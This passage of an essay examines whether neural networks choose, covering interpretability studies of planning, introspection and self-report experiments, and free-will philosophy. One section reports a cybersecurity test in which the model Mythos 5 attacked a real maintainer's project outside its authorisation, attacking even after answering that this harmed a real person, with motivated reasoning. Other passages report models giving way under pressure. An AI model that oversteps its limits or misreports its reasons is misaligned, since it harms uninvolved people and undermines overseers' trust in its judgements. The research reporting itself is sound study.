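Taufeeque and colleagues also built a puzzle in which a box could reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. At first both routes were active to a similar degree. Each direction's channel suppresses the others on the same square, as the competing units do in Usher and McClelland's model of human decisions, so the slightly stronger route soon shut down the other. When the researchers removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. A small bias in the weights that favours down over right broke the tie.

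In this puzzle, the rejected option is visible as a complete route that is active for a few ticks and then disappears. A researcher who looked only at the final activations would see one route and might conclude that the network had never represented another.

It is less clear what the network compares. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activity in a planning channel works like a value, because it rises along routes that reach a target and falls along routes that hit an obstacle. But every move in the game loses 0.1 points, so a route of ten moves should score 0.4 points less than a route of six, and the activity does not reflect this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, which gives the activity along it time to suppress the activity along the longer one. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer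 of two routes.

The network therefore selects between open routes by a race, in which the route that connects first wins. A race can pick out the shorter route without any part of the network representing how long either one is. Whether this makes the network a choice machine depends on how strictly we read Drescher's definition, because the network rejects blocked routes based on where they lead but doesn't compare the lengths of two routes that both reach the target.

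Taufeeque and colleagues understood the kernels well enough to extend the network's abilities. They made the kernels 1.4 times as strong, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle. They also found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

The DRC's design also suits Sokoban unusually well, because it keeps a separate set of numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network playing a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that suits its design less well.

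### One line of play or several

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, is partly a choice machine by design, because a separate search program takes the moves its network proposes, follows them several turns ahead and compares the results. The network can also play without the search, by processing a position once and assigning a probability to each legal move. It learned to do this from the results of earlier searches, so it might compare lines of play itself or only reproduce what those searches would conclude.

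Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network outputs only the knight move, but if it has looked ahead, its activations should also contain information about the rook move.

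Leela's network stores a separate list of numbers for each square of the chessboard, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They replaced the activations for the square where the third move would land (h4 in this example) with those from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

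They also found a part of the attention mechanism that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number there to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

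These results show that the network represents a good line of play and uses it, but not that it compares this line with others. An experienced player may recognise a familiar sacrifice and see the checkmate at once, without considering any other move. Jenner and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the network compares lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran such a test on 609 positions in which the network gave each of two good moves, A and B, a probability of about one half. Patching the square where B's follow-up would land often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. Information about where B would lead therefore affects whether the network plays A, as it should in a choice machine.

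This can happen without the two lines interacting inside the network. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's logit raises A's probability. Cruz found that the attention mechanism carried information back along each line separately. This can still be a comparison in Drescher's sense if each logit reflects what its move would lead to and the program plays the move with the highest logit. A rejected move would then look like a line of play with its own activations and a lower score at the end.

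Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the signal was weak by then. The experiments could not determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. For example, it might have learned which arrangements of pieces usually make a sacrifice work, and it could apply this to A and B without working through either line.

A network may also look ahead without the result deciding its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too.

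In 87% of these puzzles the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after both moves, and it gave a higher estimate for the correct move in 97% of the puzzles. Trying out the two moves and comparing these estimates would therefore have given a better answer than the network's own choice.

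The researchers suspected that the final layers favour safe play, which is a good habit in most positions. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved. In these cases, the network had found a move by looking ahead and then dropped it, apparently because of a general habit and not because another line led to something better.

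### Rhymes that language models prepare

Language models provide a similar test when they write rhyming couplets, because the second line has to lead up to its last word. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares this word in advance. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It wrote a line ending in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

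Here the rejected option is a word that was available to the model but went unused. The experiment shows that there were two candidates and that the chosen one shaped the words before it. It does not show that the model predicted what each line would be like and preferred one. "Rabbit" may have been more strongly associated with the carrot in the first line. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompts the researchers examined, whereas their analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

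Later tests on other models gave mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break after the first line of a couplet could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, one feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it also tends to be active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare.

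*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict the second rhyming word from activations at the line break after the first line. They worked well in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and less well in smaller ones. But the last word of the first line already fixes the rhyme, so a probe may succeed partly by detecting the sound that the next line has to match, even if the model has not yet selected a word.

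*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B begins the second line of a couplet with little planning for the rhyme. About halfway through the line, features that signal its approaching end become active and help to produce the rhyme. In one example, the first line ended in "stayed", and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". We might expect such awkward grammar from a model that started the line before it had an ending.

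Even where a model prepares a rhyme, a signal for a sound such as "-ight" only narrows the options to words like "night", "light" and "fight". It carries no information about the line that each word would require. To show that a language model compares the endings, researchers would have to find separate predictions of how the line would turn out with each word, and then change the model's choice by altering one of those predictions.

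## Can a model say why it chose?

To find out why a network made a choice, researchers record or change its activations. With a person, we would normally ask, and some philosophers think that being able to answer is part of acting intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. If a man knocks over a glass because a noise startled him, he can name a cause but had no reason. If he did it to get the waiter's attention, he had a reason and can normally say what it was. The question still applies when the answer is "no particular reason", so a shopper who picks one of two identical cans also acts intentionally.

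Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a reason explains an action only if it helped cause the action. Suppose a woman visits her aunt, and wants both to please her and to get a free dinner. If only her desire for the dinner made her go, then pleasing her aunt was a reason to visit but doesn't explain why she went, even if she sincerely believes it does.

Language models usually give a reason for a choice when asked, and some have done so even when researchers forced the choice by steering the model. By Davidson's standard, a model's answer is correct only if the reason it gives helped produce the choice.

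### People explain choices they did not make

People often fail this standard too. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

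In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu found the same effect when 50 people compared pairs of AI-written responses. Four times per person, the page where they explained their choice showed the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer, the "morning star", to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

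The swaps were easy to miss because the text was unfamiliar and people never saw the two responses side by side again. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered part of it. Someone who makes up reasons for a swapped choice may still explain her real choices correctly.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked why that one was better. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

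This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model only had to reread its first answer, which was still in the conversation. When that answer was just a letter with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, though six models still rejected nearly all the false claims. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pressed the model to change it, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time.

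### Reporting hidden preferences

To check whether a model's explanation is correct, researchers need to know what drove the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher weighted total.

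For example, suppose ceiling height has a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, so Macbeth dislikes large flats. If we ignore the other three attributes, a flat that rates 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area scores 72 − 32 = 40. A flat that rates 0.5 for height and 0.1 for area scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights they had learned. They asked the models in separate sessions how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models could not work out the answer from their own choices. Nor could the models guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

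In a second stage, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested both models on characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

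| What the researchers tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports rule out the possibility that the trained models made a lucky guess from general knowledge. The improvement on untrained preferences suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80, and the trained models came close to that.

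A model could also give an accurate report without looking inward. Someone who has often shopped for a friend can use what she knows about him both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. The models may likewise have learned facts about Macbeth and used them both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices may have separately taught the models to give matching reports, and they take no position on whether the models introspect. A further test would be to alter a model's activations to change how much weight it gives to ceiling height, and see whether its report changes too.

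Models do worse when they have to say how one particular fact affected them. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that has learned a user's opinion cannot reliably say what it would have decided without knowing it. If the model can send the question to a copy of itself that has not seen the opinion, it can get the correct answer by having the copy make the decision again, which a person cannot do.

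### Words put in a model's mouth

Before a model can explain a choice, it has to recognise the choice as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in Claude models. Lindsey showed them a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

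A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by drawing on the activations in which it had earlier prepared a different reply. To find out which, Lindsey steered the activations at the original sentence towards the concept of bread. Claude Opus 4.1 then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

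Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using steering towards another random word as a control. When Lindsey steered the model towards the right word only after its reply, while it read the follow-up question, it did not accept the word. The model therefore seems to check its reply against activations from before the reply.

It is less clear that those activations represent an intention. Steering them towards bread might have much the same effect as adding a mention of bread to the sentence, which would make "bread" a natural reply even if the model never planned to say it. Lindsey checked how well the model could still copy out the sentence, but it could copy the words correctly and still treat bread as part of the topic. He acknowledges that the model might use anything from the raw text to a fully formed plan.

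In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might plant a "thought" in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the other details in their descriptions may be invented.

Other researchers have since repeated this second experiment on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the probabilities inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model registered planted concepts even when its sampled answer denied them, so a model's denial does not prove that the information is missing. It also cites a criticism that models which pass the test cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a comparable change to their input. These models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Mechanisms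 of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, again without false alarms.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used longer texts to test whether a model can recognize what it wrote. They first found questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent games or blockbusters. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer into the model's side of the conversation, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text.

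Whether a model disowned inserted text was largely separate from whether it resisted the opinion in it. When the researchers wrote the start of Opus 4.5's answer, it went along with the inserted opinion in 28% of cases even though it said afterwards that the text was not its own. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, it returned to its usual opinion in 28% of cases without disowning the insertion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, and an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they resisted it.

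Models also relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost all such work, including most of its own successes. This looks more like guessing who did the work than remembering having done it.

### Judging one way and acting another

In July 2026 UK AISI tested how well Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and in one run it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unauthorised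 actions affected real people or organisations.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack. They started from the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs, the model then continued its task while another program invented realistic results so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

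After about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was not allowed. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts. Adding a section that directly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

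*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, a news report by Kumari, states that the model continued despite recognising that it could harm a real person. The experiment does not quite show this, because the model's answers about harm and its attacks came from separate runs. Being asked about harm may lead a model to make a judgement it would not otherwise make. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model can reason without writing, so the other runs may also have included a judgement about harm, which researchers could look for with a probe.

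The gap also doesn't show that the model's answers were insincere. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, although they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

They also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it concluded what it needed to believe in order to continue. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. People use such assistants too, so the file does not support this conclusion. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any model, favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random,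 some should have favoured the opposite view. But the maintainer was real, so bad arguments for the opposite view would have had a true conclusion, which may have made them harder to notice.

People also act against their own judgement, for example by smoking when they believe they shouldn't. Davidson argued in 1970 that such weakness of will is possible and that the action is still intentional, so a gap between a system's judgement and its actions would not by itself show that it is not an agent. However, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about harm and permission, not about what it should do overall. A thief can agree that theft is harmful and illegal and still steal without contradicting himself, if he cares more about the money. Mythos 5 might similarly give more weight to finishing its task than to avoiding harm. In either case, a developer could not predict from its answers about harm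 whether it would attack.

Reasons for holding back may be more informative. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs and a later model, Opus 5, in 1%. When Mythos 5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or outside the task. If these were the real reasons, removing the obstacles should make Mythos 5 attack more often but have little effect on Opus 5.

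## Could a machine have chosen otherwise?

Removing an obstacle to see whether a model then acts differently changes the model's situation. A harder question is whether the model could have acted differently in exactly the same situation. A language model that always takes the highest-scoring word will give the same answer whenever it performs the same calculation on the same prompt. Many people conclude that it never really chooses. Their argument has two premises:

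1. A real choice requires at least two options that are possible for the chooser at the time.
2. A program's state and input fix what it does next, so only one option is ever possible for it.

The same argument applies to people if physics is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. List (2012) points out in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that quantum mechanics seems to involve chance, but that a later theory may not. He adds that physicists disagree about whether quantum chance affects anything as large as a human being. Anyone who uses the argument against machines must accept that it may also rule out human choice, or explain why it doesn't apply to brains.

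Some philosophers reject the first premise. When the Catholic Church asked Martin Luther to withdraw his criticism, he reportedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett argues that Luther acted freely even if he could not have done otherwise, because the act was fully his own. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values. The replies below mostly keep the first premise and question the second, whose truth depends on what "possible" means.

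### What an automaton can do but won't

John McCarthy (2000) defined what a machine can do in a way that applies even to deterministic systems. His example has three simple machines, or automata, connected by wires. Each automaton's state is a whole number that starts at 0.

- Automaton 1 sends the signal 2 while it is in state 0 and the signal 1 in any other state. It leaves state 0 after the first step.
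- Automaton 2 adds to its own state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- Automaton 3 stays in state 0 and always sends the signal 0.

Automaton 2 therefore goes from state 0 to 2, then to 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. McCarthy determines what an automaton can do by disconnecting its output wire and asking what would happen if someone fed in other signals instead. If automaton 1's wire carried a 1 at the first step, automaton 2 would go to state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. Automaton 3 cannot do this, because automaton 1 would still send its 2 and the signal from automaton 3 could only add to it.

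McCarthy argues that a robot should use roughly this notion of "can" when deciding what to do. Until the robot has worked out what it will do, it has to treat everything its outputs could achieve as available. A chess program that examined only the move it was going to play would need the result of its calculation before starting it.

This notion doesn't depend on what is inside the automaton. A box that could only send 2 would pass the same test if it were connected to the same wire. By this standard, an ordinary thermostat can leave the heating off in a cold room.

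McCarthy deals with such cases by disconnecting the machine at a different point. If we disconnect a person at the joints and ask what movements would achieve, the person counts as able to jump over a building. If we instead disconnect the nerves that control the muscles, the person can no longer make that jump but can ride a unicycle, even without having learned how. If we imagine a part of the brain that only makes decisions, and disconnect that, the person cannot dial the President's private number without knowing the number.

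What a language model can do also depends on which part of it we imagine replacing. If we replace its output words, it can write a stranger's password, because some sequence of characters spells that password, but it cannot if we replace only an internal signal that determines which question it answers. McCarthy thinks that several notions of "can" are useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. Under the narrowest, a person could do only what they actually do, which would make the word superfluous.

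### Whether the past leaves any options open

The main objection to accounts like McCarthy's is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1970s. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. We have no choice about either, so we have no choice about what follows from them. Similarly, automaton 1's first signal follows from its rule and its starting state, and it had no choice about those. Feeding a different signal into the wire shows what would happen if something else controlled the wire, not that automaton 1 could have sent that signal.

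Fischer (2003), in a review of Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*, explains why this argument is so persuasive. When we think several paths are open to us, we picture each as a continuation of the actual past under the actual laws of nature. A benefit at the end of a path matters to our decision only if we can "get there from here".

But in a deterministic world only one path is open in this sense, and a chooser usually can't tell which one until it has compared several. Fischer could agree and still say that the rejected paths were never open. McCarthy's account explains why a chooser needs to treat its options as available, but it doesn't allow for more than one continuation of the same past.

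Drescher questions whether we have no choice about the past. If physics is deterministic, he raises his right hand now if and only if the state of the universe a billion years ago was one that leads to his raising it. He can neither change nor cause that past state, but he argues that he has as much choice about whether it was such a state as he has about raising his hand.

This answers the consequence argument by rejecting one of its premises. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers think the consequences of denying that the past and the laws are fixed are too hard to accept. Fischer finds it hard to believe in a different past for each path a person could take. Drescher's argument depends on what would be the case if someone acted differently, and he acknowledges that he has no complete theory of this.

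Drescher has a simpler reply to the claim that a choice isn't real if its outcome is fixed. When a computer adds a list of numbers, it really adds them, even though the total is fixed in advance. Drescher sees choosing as a computation too. An agent that did nothing because the future was already settled would get less of what it wanted than one that compared its options.

The comparison with addition shows that a process can matter even if its result is fixed, because different numbers would have given a different total. But the first premise says that choice requires more than one possible action, and addition has no such requirement. Someone who accepts that premise can agree that the computation takes place and still deny that it is a choice.

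### A chess program that could have castled

Dennett compares two deterministic chess programs to show that "it could have castled" can be true and informative. Suppose programs A and B each lose a game that they would have saved by castling, a move that shifts the king to safety. If we restart the computer in exactly the same state, both programs will play the same losing moves. But suppose we replay each game 1,000 times with small changes, such as slightly more computing time. A castles in 300 of the replays, while B never does because its programmer forgot to include the move.

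In this sense, A could have castled and B could not. This difference, which an exact replay could not reveal, helps explain how they play and what their programmers should fix. A narrowly missed a good move, while B will lose in the same way whenever it needs to castle.

Taylor and Dennett (2010) explain in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* that calling something possible means that it happens in at least one of a chosen set of possible worlds, so whether it was possible depends on which worlds we include. Their example is the philosopher John Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. If Austin was a terrible golfer, we should not include worlds in which he had years of expensive lessons. But Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to include only worlds that were identical to ours up to the moment of the putt. Dennett also argues that nobody can assess an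 ability by "replaying the tape", in an exchange with the writer Sam Harris that Miessler quotes in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*.

Researchers already test language models in roughly this way when they repeat a prompt many times or vary its wording. If a model answers "chicken" on one occasion but "steak" in 27 of 100 repetitions, it could have answered "steak" in Taylor and Dennett's sense.

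Fischer agrees that scientists need broad notions of possibility, partly because they never know the complete past, but he doesn't think this makes the narrower notion unimportant for freedom. A pianist locked out of the concert hall still has the ability to play, but cannot play now. Similarly, someone could accept that program A has the ability to castle but say that its exact state prevented it from doing so in that game. Dennett's method measures the ability, and the disagreement is over whether a real choice requires more. List objects instead that Taylor and Dennett's choice of worlds can seem ad hoc.

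### Possibility at different levels

List's own account gives a more systematic way to decide which differences to ignore. Suppose a system has four detailed states, or microstates, where 1 always leads to 3 and 2 always leads to 4. A coarser description treats 1 and 2 as the same macrostate, A, but treats 3 as B and 4 as C.

| Microstate now | Next microstate | Macrostate now | Next macrostate |
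|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | B |
| 2 | 4 | A | C |

In List's definition, a system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some time also match at all later times. The system's two detailed histories differ from the start, so it is deterministic at the detailed level. Its two coarser histories both begin with A and then diverge, so it is not deterministic at the coarser level.

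List argues that human actions belong to the coarser level. The same beliefs and desires can correspond to many different arrangements of neurons, so a person's state of mind may be compatible with more than one action even if the state of every particle is compatible with only one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) extends this argument to machines, whose microstates are the states of their electronic circuits. In List's view, explaining an agent's actions by its goals assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them and takes one on that basis.

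One objection is that the answer seems open only because we don't know what determines it. Suppose that a language model always takes the first dish in the prompt. It will answer "chicken" to "chicken or steak?" and "steak" to "steak or chicken?". If we describe both prompts only as a menu of chicken and steak, either answer is possible, because that description leaves out the order. Anyone who knew the order could predict the answer. In a similar example from McCarthy, a human may be unable to tell which of two moves a chess program will play, while a being that could follow its electronics would know.

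List can reply that a macrostate doesn't describe anyone's knowledge, because the two prompts present the same menu whether or not anyone knows their order. He also argues that we should accept the options that our best theories of behaviour refer to, just as we accept other things that good scientific theories require. If economists can't explain what people buy without assuming that those people have options, this is a reason to think the options are real.

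This answers the charge of ignorance, but not the consequence argument. If the system is in microstate 1, it will go to B. To reach C, it would have had to be in microstate 2, so its detailed past would have been different. List keeps only the coarse past fixed, while Fischer keeps everything fixed. They therefore disagree about how much of the past has to stay the same when we ask what an agent could have done. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further, using a probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism also rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents.

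A further problem arises if the coarse description includes a person's preferences. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks and always orders one in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order. He says that he still has a choice each time, because being predictable is different from being unable to do otherwise. But if his state includes this preference, and if people take what they most prefer, according to our best theory, only one order can follow. A beer would then be possible only in the sense that it was on the menu and the waiter would have brought it if List had asked. This sense of "possible" resembles McCarthy's "can". Peck similarly argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List remains committed to a hypothetical kind of possibility, despite trying to avoid it.

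List and McCarthy disagree about ordinary chess programs. McCarthy grants them a little free will because they consider alternatives. List doesn't, because a rule that assigns one move to each position explains their play equally well without mentioning options. He thinks the verdict could be different for an AI system too complex for such an explanation to be practical. But what is practical depends partly on our computing power and our skill at analysing networks. A better method of analysis could remove our reason for crediting a system with options, even though the system had not changed.

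### Does randomness help?

Language models often sample their words at random, but this usually still leaves the program's state with only one possible next step, because the random numbers come from a formula. A toy version starts with a number called the seed, multiplies it by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, then repeats these steps on each result. From a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. If numbers below 8 mean "chicken" and the rest mean "steak", the program will order chicken twice, steak three times and then chicken again whenever it starts from that seed.

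Real generators are much more complicated but work on the same principle. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Taylor and Dennett as saying that chess programs with such a generator would play the same varied series of games each time someone restarted the computer. The seed is part of the program's state, so the second premise still holds.

A model's answer sometimes varies even with a fixed seed. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. This variation need not be truly random either, since it can depend on other users' requests to the server.

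A Geiger counter detects the decay of individual atoms. If such quantum events are undetermined, a computer program connected to the counter would have a source of true randomness and could give different answers with exactly the same past and laws. This would satisfy Fischer's demand for paths that branch from a fixed past. Taylor and Dennett think true randomness adds nothing worthwhile, because hardly anyone could distinguish the results from those of a good pseudorandom formula.

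Chance also threatens control. Suppose two identical diners have the same tastes and thoughts about the menu, but an atom decays in only one diner's brain, so one orders chicken and the other steak. Nothing about either diner explains the difference. In *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, Dupré (1995) dismisses the idea that quantum events in the brain could produce free will, because people who want free will do not want to be random action generators.

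Raising a language model's temperature has a similar effect. At a very high temperature, all words become almost equally likely, so the model's scores hardly affect which word it produces.

### Random options, reasoned selection

Two-stage models are meant to keep the benefits of chance without losing control. A partly random process generates options, then the agent evaluates them and selects one without further chance. William James described a version in the nineteenth century. According to Information Philosopher's *Daniel Dennett*, Dennett proposed another in 1978 and named it after the poet Paul Valéry.

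Edwards, in *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will*, compares the idea with the immune system. The body makes about a billion B lymphocytes a day, each producing a different antibody. Enzymes create this variety by cutting and rearranging genes, largely at random. The body can't design an antibody to fit a new microbe, so it makes a huge number and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind.

A programmer can build the same arrangement by having a language model write ten answers at random and a second network return the one it scores highest. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of containing a certain good idea. The chance that at least one of the ten contains it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the second network always gives the highest scores to answers with that idea, the system will return one of them about 65% of the time and an answer without the idea the other 35%.

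With true randomness, this system could have returned a different answer from the same starting point, and whatever it returns is the best of the answers it generated. It therefore has more control than a system that picks one answer at random. But it does not control whether a good answer is among the ten, and once the ten exist, only one result can follow. If two people with the same values decide differently because an idea occurred to only one of them, the difference is still a matter of luck.

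Dennett's 1978 model does not need true chance. He suggested that deliberation would work just as well if the ideas that occurred to a person depended on something arbitrary but determined, such as what they had for breakfast. Variety in those ideas gives the second stage more to choose from, and a formula can supply that variety. On this view, two-stage models describe a good way to make decisions, but they are no reply to someone who thinks determinism rules out choice.

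*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) instead puts the randomness last. In one example, an agent has to reach a place up to ten kilometres away. It normally drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is good. After it has made this predictable choice, a switch may make it choose again at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

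If the four options are equally likely, the switch will overturn the first choice three times out of four. The agent might walk ten kilometres in heavy rain, and no later stage would stop it. Sanchis argues that an agent with only the random part would behave erratically, which is why the model includes a predictable part. But whenever the switch operates, the random part determines what the agent finally does. Such an agent is harder to predict than one that generates options at random and then evaluates them, but it has less control over its actions.

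### Agents as causes

Some philosophers conclude that neither determined nor random events can be choices. On agent-causal views, which Roderick Chisholm defended in the 1960s, a person causes an action directly, and no earlier event makes them do so. When a diner orders steak, the diner causes the order, rather than a desire, a calculation or a decaying atom inside them.

If this is right, Drescher's account leaves out what matters most. A network may compare two options and produce an output, but this is a series of events inside the network, which does not itself start anything. Random sampling adds an uncaused event, which does not make the network the cause either.

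Agent causation faces its own version of the luck problem. Suppose again that two identical diners have the same reasons, but one orders chicken and the other steak. Agent-causal theorists say each diner used a power to settle which dish to order. But nothing about the diners beforehand explains why one used it to order chicken and the other to order steak, so critics say the difference is still luck.

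It is also hard to see how anyone could test for this power. A diner who used it could make exactly the same choices as one whose orders depended partly on chance. Brain measurements would show events with or without earlier causes, and a theorist could attribute the uncaused ones to either chance or the agent. The same would be true of a network connected to a Geiger counter. Someone who thinks people have the power but machines don't therefore needs a further reason, such as a belief that only living or conscious things can have it.

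## Is machine choice evidence of agency?

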